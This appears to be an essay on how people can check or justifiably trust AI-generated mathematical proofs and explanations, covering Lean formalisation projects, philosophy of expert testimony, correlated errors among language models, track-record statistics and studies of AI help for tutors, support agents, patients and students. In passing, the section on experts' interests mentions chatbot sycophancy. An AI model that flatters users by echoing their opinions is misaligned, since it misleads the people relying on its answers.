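On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a complete Lean proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements, which OpenAI put in separate files, at 55.6 kilobytes. Someone who trusts Lean's kernel has to read only the statements, which cuts the reading by a factor of 379.

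But the twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with its standard meaning. Two of the results need only three definitions each, while a result on a problem that matters for cryptography needs 40, including its own version of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some of the 218 were probably unavoidable, since no library defines everything, but Kallel and El Louadi say using library definitions wherever they exist would have left much less to check.

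They estimate that the right reader could get through one of the statements, which has 223 lines and 22 definitions, in an afternoon. They think certifying that it means what it should would take days and require a specialist who is also fluent in Lean. Nobody timed this, but the gap between the two estimates is plausible, because even short definitions can take a long time to compare with a research literature. According to OpenAI's own records, AI agents had reviewed the files.

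That statement concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group. OpenAI's result is a counterexample. Within a day, a critic objected that its groups don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI disagreed, and some onlookers asked language models who was right. Kallel and El Louadi think nobody can settle the objection by reading the statement alone.

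That seems too pessimistic. Kallel and El Louadi themselves say the statement includes the disputed condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups meet it, and any remaining doubt must concern the other definitions. They say one of these may be too narrow, and an expert could examine it without following the construction of the groups.

### Can a machine compare the statement with its meaning?

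Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can settle whether a formal statement faithfully expresses an informal question. A computer could compare the two only if it had a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version against the original. Each further formal version would need the same check, so the last comparison is always a human judgement.

The argument shows that no formal proof can establish faithfulness, but an AI system can still be good at noticing where a statement goes wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. Two AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People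 confirmed the findings before making corrections. As in the audit of research reports, much of the improvement came from an AI pointing out something that people had missed but could then confirm.

Errors of this kind are common. Another collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample of comparisons to see how often people and AI agents get them wrong. That would give a catch rate and a false alarm rate for each, and show whether it is safer to have a person make the last comparison.

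### The human part in the Poincaré project

In the early 2000s, Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the claim that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is equivalent to a three-dimensional sphere. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn a book-length account of the proof into about 2.8 million lines of Lean. After months of preparation, the main phase took slightly more than two weeks. AI subscriptions and rented servers cost about $25,000, not counting the mathematicians' time.

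There was too much code to review line by line, so the team divided the proof into 90 milestones and had mathematicians review the statement of each one. First, reviewers compared each statement with the mathematical sources and with what later steps would need. Then they looked at the statement as Lean had interpreted it, including details the code leaves implicit, to find unintended assumptions.

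In one review, the mathematicians saw that the statement of a result about deforming families of curves assumed that a surface joins two loops, which the other assumptions did not guarantee. The mistake was very unlikely to lead to a false final theorem, since Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove a false intermediate result. But agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to prove it.

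The timing of the review also seems to have mattered. In an earlier attempt, the team let agents write code first and reviewed it afterwards. The agents produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and feedback came too late to change what they were working on. The team then started again with statements that mathematicians reviewed before or during the proof work. Other things had also changed, including the preparation already done, so the comparison can't show how much reviewing earlier contributed.

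The team wrote the final theorem using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so a reader who trusts the library has no other definitions to check. Comparing that statement with the conjecture takes a tiny fraction of the work of proving it. Cases like this refute premise 2, that checking takes as much work as producing. They also count against premise 3, because many mathematicians who could never have proved the conjecture can confirm that the statement is the right one, though they need to know what its terms mean, which a newcomer wouldn't.

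### Verified and still unexplained

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible close to a given point. The conjecture says that if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. In July 2026, a mathematician announced a counterexample in three variables, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable:

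$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm at once. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map isn't reversible. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example with Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which is dated the day of the announcement.

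The formula doesn't show why it works. The mathematician Terence Tao set out to explain why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, but a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 numbers to adjust. Tao writes that the example looks like "a massive miracle" when presented as a bare formula.

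The map amounts to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplied together to give the quadratic. So the same cubic arises in three ways, which is why different inputs can give the same output. Close to any one input, the linear factor stays distinct from the other two, so the map is reversible there. A reader who has followed this would expect a third input that gives (−1/4, 0, 0), and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) is that input.

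In one step, Tao restricts the polynomials in a particular way to get a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. A calculation shows that the restriction works, but he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, are even less satisfied. They can explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but consider the coefficients unexplained, although Tao's construction reproduces them. People disagree about when they have understood a proof, even one that a machine has verified.

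Most AI-generated proofs aren't checked this way. Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that websites collecting mathematical problems, such as the Erdős problems database, already hold dozens of them. For many, no expert has volunteered to verify the proof, and several submitters said they weren't qualified to. Tao finds that AI systems write with almost flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial steps and rush through, or even obscure, the new ones.

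Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. When a human author struggled with a step, the text often includes an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to slow down. A proof in which every step reads equally smoothly can be easier to read but take more work to check, because the checker has to give every step the same attention or guess where the difficulty lies.

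Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a machine has verified it. This standard is sensible for a journal but too strict for someone who only needs to know whether a statement is true. Mathematicians needed only the formula for a counterexample, without an explanation, to know they should stop trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions.

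In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, publicly declared that solving major problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve such problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous ones as a benchmark. Gusev and Bernal Neira share their concern about rushed announcements but don't think that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful.

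OpenAI's ten results show that a proof can be valid and still be hard to understand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 written assessments of these results and found no confirmed error in a main result. But one specialist found parts of the eighth proof too compressed to verify independently, even though Lean had accepted the formal version. The audit also records a false alarm in which a reviewer objected to a formula after PDF text-extraction software dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

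### When review takes longer than discovery

Formal checking would have helped most with a proof like the one in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026). AdaBoost is a method that trains a classifier in rounds, giving more weight to the examples it got wrong. Since 2012, researchers had asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. Wang used GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a counterexample in roughly two weeks, but verifying it took over a month.

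A program confirmed 16 finite facts by exact arithmetic, but people had to check the rest of the argument and whether each fact supported the step that used it. Wang blames the long review mainly on gaps and ambiguities in the models' presentation of the proof. Asking the models to criticise their own work removed some false claims but didn't catch every error. Newer models made checking easier by reducing the counterexample from 10^30 training examples to 2,500 and simplifying the proof.

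The review took longer than finding the counterexample with AI, but Wang is confident that it took far less work than producing the proof without AI would have. Only the second comparison bears on premise 2, where production effort means the effort a person would need alone. Nobody can measure that effort for a previously unsolved problem, but Wang's judgement is credible because the problem had been open for more than a decade. Wang thinks AI mostly shifted human effort from generating arguments to verifying them. A researcher who sets aside time only for finding an argument will therefore not have enough to check it.

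### Fields without a proof checker

Readers in medicine, law or history have no kernel to check whether an argument is valid, so they have to check that themselves as well as work out what its claims mean. The finance student who recomputed ChatGPT's example checked the arithmetic, much as a kernel would, but still didn't know whether the formula suited the purpose.

Unlike ordinary explanations, formal proofs also expose missing assumptions. A chatbot's account of the t-test reads just as smoothly if it omits the assumption that the measurements are independent, but someone trying to prove in Lean that the test works would get stuck until they wrote that assumption down. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that uses Lean and AI agents to check proofs in statistics papers, labels steps that need an assumption the paper doesn't state and lists the assumptions that a person still has to check. In the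 blood pressure example, someone would still have to read the paper to find out whether the measurements were independent.

Software comes closest to mathematics, since programmers can prove that a program meets its specification. But as Kallel and El Louadi point out, such a proof doesn't show that the specification describes the security that people wanted.

Where formal proof is impractical, a second AI can check proofs in place of the kernel, with weaker guarantees. An and Xu (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations*, used an AI system that wrote 66 candidate proofs in ordinary mathematical language and passed 14 of them. An expert confirmed that all 14 were correct. That is encouraging, but if one in six of the proofs that such a system passes were wrong, it would still get 14 right in a row about 8% of the time. An and Xu don't say how many of the 52 rejected proofs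 were correct, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Their expert also had the advantage of working in a field where people can usually agree on whether a proof is right.

Partial checks could also make people less careful about meaning. Kallel and El Louadi observe that mathematicians who read a proof line by line noticed in passing whether its statement made sense. Once a machine checks the lines, someone has to examine the statement on purpose. The same may be true for a lawyer whose software confirms that every cited case exists. If she had looked up the cases by hand, she might have noticed that one of them doesn't support her argument.

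## Relying on explanations one has not checked

People who accept a theorem because Lean has verified its proof have usually never looked at Lean's kernel and rely on the people who have. Premise 1, that an AI explanation is worth having only if its user can check it, rules out relying on an AI system in this way.

The worked example counts against that premise, because the newcomer would be right far more often by accepting the better system's explanations unchecked than by working alone. But he doesn't know how accurate the system is, so he needs some other reason to trust it. Philosophers have discussed the same problem as it applies to human experts.

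### Why people believe experts they can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins by noting how much he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He doubts he could ever follow the mathematics of relativity. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, such as the inquiry she has carried out. Hardwig doesn't count them as evidence for the claim itself, but he thinks they make it rational for the layperson to believe it.

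The alternative to relying on others is to learn enough to judge for oneself. That may be possible for any one belief, but nobody has time to do it for all of them. Hardwig writes that if he tried, his beliefs would be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient can object to a diagnosis, but it takes medical training to judge whether the objection is sound.

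Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't know how a given number in it was obtained. If premise 1 also held for human work, the article would be worth little to most of its authors.

Hardwig allows some exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree, the layperson should usually suspend belief.

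Hardwig's argument applies less easily to a chatbot. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, and a user can seldom tell whether such inquiry lies behind a chatbot's answer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that peer review and penalties for dishonesty support the credibility of human experts, and that AI systems need similar institutions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses a definition of authority that suits chatbots better. It requires only that the authority be in a much better position than the person consulting it, and that this person correctly recognise the difference. A chatbot could then be an authority on statistics for a newcomer but not for a statistician.

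### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that Hardwig portrays a layperson's trust as blind. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A user deciding whether to believe a chatbot can look for all five, but some are much weaker evidence about AI systems than about people.

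A novice often can't judge experts' arguments directly, but he may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign that the first has greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models without internet access. Answers that scored higher for relevance to the question tended to score lower for correctness, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were the right ones.

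Agreement can be just as misleading. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing his opinion from a hundred followers adds no evidence beyond hearing it from him. A second person's agreement is evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first person is right than when the first person is wrong.

Suppose two AI systems each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. The odds that the first system's answer is right are four to one. If the second system gives the same answer, the odds become

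$$4 \times \frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

Suppose two AI systems each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the second agrees with 80% of the first's right answers and about 7% of its wrong ones, so an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right. If the second instead agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, an answer they agree on is only 86% likely to be right, not much better than the 80% for one system alone.

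AI models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item.

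Progress in AI may not solve this, since more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Consulting models from different families doesn't help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used two methods of reading models' internal activity to measure how often two models both accept a false statement. With one method, the rate was 9.8% for models from the same family and 8.9% for models from different families. With the other, the rate was slightly higher for different families (8.9%) than for the same family (8.4%).

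Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly is also a weak test of whether its answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

To check a model without knowing the subject, Gorbett and colleagues ask it separately about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After they corrected for the models' bias toward answering yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models had both accepted. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one passes the check just as a correct model does. A newcomer therefore has reason to doubt a chatbot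 that fails the check, but passing is only weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

Appraisals of competence are easier to find. People have degrees and professional licences, and AI systems have benchmark scores, many of them public. Marchal and colleagues complain that most factual benchmarks consist of narrow questions from fixed sources, and want agreed standards of competence for each field before AI systems take on specialised work there. The Colombian results show why a score can mislead. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap has no exact meaning. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, so the multiple-choice test is a good guide to which model is better, though a poor one to how often its explanations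 are right.

Evidence about interests is easy to get but doesn't help much in choosing a chatbot. Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But the company behind every commercial chatbot profits when people trust it, so this interest doesn't distinguish one from another. Knowing about sycophancy is more useful, because a user can guard against it by keeping her own opinion out of the question.

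Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who can't judge an expert's answers when she gives them may still be able to judge her record, because some answers become easy to judge later. Only an astronomer can work out today whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether the recommended repair worked.

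People can build records of this kind for an AI system by noting whether its code runs or its repairs work. But these records only cover results. If an air conditioner works after a repair, the chatbot that suggested the repair may still have been wrong about what had failed. Many explanations, such as an account of what a regression coefficient measures, never lead to an event that shows whether they were right, so someone has to check a sample of them.

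### How many checks make a track record

Suppose a user picks 30 of a chatbot's explanations at random, checks them perfectly and finds no errors. If the chatbot's error rate is $e$, the chance of finding none is $(1-e)^{30}$, which falls below 5% once $e$ exceeds 9.5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 10%.

A checker who catches only a share $c$ of the errors finds a given explanation wrong with probability $ce$. After $n$ checks without a rejection, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence comes from

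$$(1 - c\,e)^n = 0.05$$

The table applies this to catch rates from the worked example and the experiments, leaving out false alarms.

| Checker | Catch rate | Error rates that 30 clean checks rule out | Clean checks needed to rule out error rates above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 100% | Above 9.5% | 29 |
| Expert in the worked example | 70% | Above 13.6% | 42 |
| Experts who scored teaching videos | 44% | Above 21.6% | 67 |
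| Learners of statistics | 15% | Above 63% | 199 |

Someone who catches 15% of errors could find none in 30 checks even if the chatbot is wrong more often than it is right. At half an hour each, the 199 checks he needs would take about 100 hours, and by then he would probably have learned enough that he was no longer a newcomer.

Accepting an unchecked explanation is better than leaving the question open if the AI is right often enough to make up for the harm a false belief would do. The perfect checker knows that the chatbot is right at least 90% of the time, so she can accept its explanations even if a false belief does nine times as much harm as a true one does good. The newcomer can be sure only that it is right at least about 37% of the time, so he should accept its explanations only if a false belief does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good.

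False alarms make his position worse. If he wrongly rejects 5% of correct explanations, a chatbot that is always right has only a 21% chance of getting through 30 checks without a rejection. On average, he would reject one or two of its 30 explanations, and about three of 30 from a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Those numbers are too close for him to tell which chatbot he has. He also probably doesn't know his own catch rate, so he can't correct for it.

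A newcomer therefore has to rely on a track record compiled by people who catch most errors. Those people must check a random sample of explanations. If they check only answers that look suspicious, or examples a company picked for its advertising, the calculation doesn't apply.

### Why a record may not carry over to another subject

Many people test a chatbot on a subject they know. An economist can ask it about inflation and catch most of its errors, and if it does well, she may then trust it about her medication. But even 30 good answers about economics don't show that its answers about medicine are reliable. The chatbot may have learned from plenty of reliable text on one subject and little on the other. She probably also asks better questions about economics and includes the details that matter.

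An AI system that has been reliable on harder questions in a subject may not be reliable on easier ones. AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at hard ones, although people usually expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage an easy one. In the Colombian test, reliability differed between areas of law and was highest on questions of medium complexity. The easiest questions included whether a given legal norm exists, which a layperson might expect a system that handles harder questions to know.

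Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to an AI tool's record of successes and failures. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants saw it fail once, three times or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

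| Error rate participants saw | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors bid less, as the researchers had predicted, but bids fell by only six cents while the expected reward in the last column fell by 20. The expected reward is a rough standard for judging the bids, because participants wrote their own descriptions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could do it well. That doubt would better explain why bids were low in general than why they differed so little.

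The researchers had also predicted that failures on easy diagrams would discourage people more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less when all five failures had been on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues leave to future research how people use an AI's record on one kind of task, such as diagrams, to judge it on another, such as mathematics.

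Participants in this experiment also had a big advantage over people who read AI explanations, because they could see whether each diagram was right and received a summary of the errors before they bid. Yet they barely adjusted to this accurate, visible record, so publishing a chatbot's error rate may not be enough to make people rely on the chatbot appropriately.

### Checking once for many readers

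Another way to help people who can't check explanations is to have an expert check them first. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied this in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. Its two halves, microeconomics and macroeconomics, count equally in a single exam. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates text and audio from uploaded documents, to make podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A tutor the students knew checked everything against the course materials and corrected it. The students received it under her name with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

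Each year's class had 85 students. The table gives their average marks out of 50.

| Year | Microeconomics | Macroeconomics |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| 2024/25 | 34.26 | 34.85 (with AI materials) |
| Change | −1.61 | +0.73 |

Dang and Nguyen estimate the effect as the difference between the two changes, 2.34 marks. About three quarters of it came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students. The number of students scoring below 30 marks fell from 20 to nine in macroeconomics and rose from six to 16 in microeconomics, a relative improvement of 24.7 percentage points. The researchers found no clear effect among students with high marks.

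The evidence that the materials caused this is weak. The estimate assumes that, without them, macroeconomics marks would have fallen as much as microeconomics marks did, and one earlier year of data is not enough to test that. Nearly half of the 24.7 points comes from worse microeconomics results. Students may have spent more revision time on macroeconomics, the half with new materials, which would raise their macroeconomics marks and lower their microeconomics marks without any overall gain in learning. Low marks in macroeconomics may also have been unusually common in 2023/24. When the researchers leave out the lowest-scoring students from that year, the result for marks below 30 remains, but the average effect becomes uncertain.

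Even if the materials did help, the study can't show that the checking did. Students got new podcasts and quizzes at the same time as they got verified content, and quizzes can help weaker students whoever writes them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign students to the checked or unchecked version, an experiment Dang and Nguyen propose. They don't report how many errors the tutor found, so we can't tell how much harm the unchecked version would have done.

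The case for sharing the work of checking is stronger, because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 200 students will read a study guide that contains ten errors. If each student spends half an hour checking it and catches 15% of the errors, they spend 100 hours between them and each still misses eight or nine errors. If an expert spends one hour checking it and catches 70%, the work takes 18 seconds per student and three errors remain. In the economics course, making and checking the materials took about two and a half hours by the tutor's own estimate, or 1.8 minutes per student. People who share AI material without checking it leave this work to the recipients, most of whom are worse at it.

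This works only for explanations that many people need. An expert can't check every private conversation between a student and a chatbot in advance, but she can check a random sample. If she checked 42 and found no errors, she could rule out an error rate above 10%, according to the earlier table. At 15 minutes each, the checks would take ten and a half hours, or about three minutes for each of 200 students, and all of the students could rely on the resulting track record.

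Students may stop thinking about whether the material is right. One told the researchers, "If she says it's okay, then I'm okay." Another said the label had made him more critical, because he could ask deeper questions instead of wondering whether the basics were correct. These comments come from informal interviews, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

A newcomer who stops checking loses little protection, since he would have missed most of the errors anyway, but the class as a whole can lose a lot. Suppose the expert has missed an error, and each of 200 students independently has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. If the label makes them less attentive and each student's chance falls to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

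Dang and Nguyen warn that a label showing that material has been checked can stay in place after the checking has become careless. AI systems produce material so easily that a tutor may soon have four times as much to check in the same hour. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a log of what the tutor checked and when, how long it took, and what she changed. If she keeps finding many errors in the drafts, students have good reason to suspect that she has missed some too.

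## Who gains from AI explanations

Several experiments have compared more and less skilled people using the same AI system, and in some the less skilled gained more. We would not expect this if AI explanations helped only people who already know the subject, because beginners should then gain nothing from AI advice that nobody has checked for them.

### Tutors and non-tutors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people (47 trained tutors and 48 from an online panel) to judge whether tutors had praised a student well for solving a maths problem. Everyone first learned to count praise as good if it mentioned what the student achieved and credited effort rather than talent. GPT-4 then labelled each reply as good or bad praise, sometimes with written reasons or highlighted words. The researchers arranged the tasks so that 80% of the labels were right. Participants could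 follow or ignore the labels and did not have to check them.

In the table, the figures with AI are averages over the four versions of the labels. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the label was wrong had rejected the label.

| | Non-tutors | Tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 71.4% | 69.6% |
| Right with AI | 75.5% | 71.6% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 20% | 30% |
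| Correct labels rejected | 11% | 18% |

These averages give a $d'$ of about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors caught more wrong labels only because they were more willing to reject labels overall. Either group would have scored 80% by accepting every label.

GPT-4 made its mistakes on questions that people also found hard. Without AI, participants got just over half of those questions wrong, compared with about a quarter of the others.

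This is weaker evidence against the conclusion than it looks. The tutors were 22 years old on average and, without AI, did no better than the non-tutors, so the study didn't really compare people who know the subject with people who don't. The difference between the two groups' gains could also be due to chance. But the non-tutors' results suggest that people can gain from an AI system that is somewhat more accurate than they are, even if they can hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI explained its label with reasons or highlighting, people took four to six seconds longer per reply than with the label alone and were not significantly more accurate.

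### New and experienced support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found a much larger difference between the gains of beginners and those of experienced workers. They studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. About 1,600 of them received an AI assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies and linked to company documents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a slight fall in quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

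The researchers measured how many problems agents resolved, rather than what share of the suggestions was right. To improve quality, the developers gave extra weight to chats by the best agents when training the system, and it offered no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. Agents still had to judge each suggestion, and they followed only 38% of them.

But a bad suggestion was often easy to discover. If a customer can't log in, the assistant might suggest asking whether caps lock is on. The agent learns from the customer's reply whether that was the problem, even if the agent would never have thought of it. This quick test may explain why beginners gained so much without knowing the product well.

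The company's managers decided who got the assistant and when, so differences between agents could have affected the results. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning an AI assistant to support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Customers' ratings again improved most for the weaker agents. The top fifth of agents received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. These agents also kept customers waiting longer when they used the assistant, possibly because it interrupted a routine that already worked.

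Across all the agents, however, the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers came back. The higher ratings may therefore reflect faster service more than better solutions. In both companies, the assistant also wrote messages for agents to send, and an agent can send a useful message without understanding why it works.

### When the public asks about symptoms

Members of the public did not benefit from using language models in a medical experiment, although the models did very well alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers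 randomly assigned them to one of three models from 2024, including GPT-4o, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People in the control group, who relied on internet searches and their own knowledge, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used AI. The two groups chose the right course of action about equally often.

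The first problem was communication between the users and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the models advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

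Then people failed to pick out the right suggestions. On average, the models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in the end, 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues describe this as another failure of communication, but a checker also has to separate right suggestions from wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how often users considered the right condition and rejected it, or how often they overlooked it.

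The first failure matters for any estimate of an AI system's accuracy, because a test that gives the model the whole case measures how well it answers a good question. A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck is important may not mention it, and the model may then correctly explain a different illness. So a user's lack of knowledge can make an explanation less accurate even before the user tries to check it.

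Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead to better results for patients. The experiment also didn't compare laypeople with doctors, so although it shows that laypeople failed to gain, it can't show that only people with medical knowledge would have gained.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in which researchers gave randomly selected small business owners in Kenya an assistant based on GPT-4. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The average effect on revenue and profit was not distinguishable from zero.

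Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they acted on. That supports the view that people need to know the subject to choose well among an AI's suggestions. However, a struggling owner may also lack money or live in a poor area, and advice that suits a thriving shop may then be bad for hers.

Dang and Nguyen, who ran the study of tutor-checked materials, suggest that such contrasts depend on who bears the "judgement burden", their term for the expertise and effort needed to separate usable AI output from unusable output. They expect the most knowledgeable users to gain most when users do this work themselves, and weaker users to gain most when someone else has done it in advance. They put the software company's assistant in the second category because its developers had trained it on the chats of successful agents.

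That is only part of the explanation, since those agents still had to decide what to send and ignored most of the suggestions. Unlike the Kenyan owners, they also found out during the chat whether a suggestion worked. A shopkeeper who lowers her prices may wait months and still not know whether the advice, a new competitor or the season changed her profits. The support assistant may also have given better advice, because it covered a narrow range of problems. Without accuracy figures for either system, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

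### When the aim is to learn

In the general model, time spent checking counts as a loss. But a student may learn the subject by comparing an explanation with a textbook or working through an example, and a correct answer to a homework problem is worth little in itself. An explanation can therefore help her even if it saves her no time, and it can hurt her if it saves a lot of time by letting her skip that work.

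*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sungu, 2025) describes this second case. In a randomised experiment at a high school in Turkey, students practised maths with unrestricted GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with a textbook and notes. Students with unrestricted access did better than the textbook group on the practice problems but worse in the exam, which they took without the AI. Students given hints avoided this drop, but Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, point out that they learned no more than the textbook group.

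The experiment can't fully separate the harm of ready-made answers from the harm of wrong ones. The obvious explanation for the harm is that students with unrestricted access took the answers and skipped the work, but Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) note in *AI Meets the Classroom* that the version with hints also made fewer errors.

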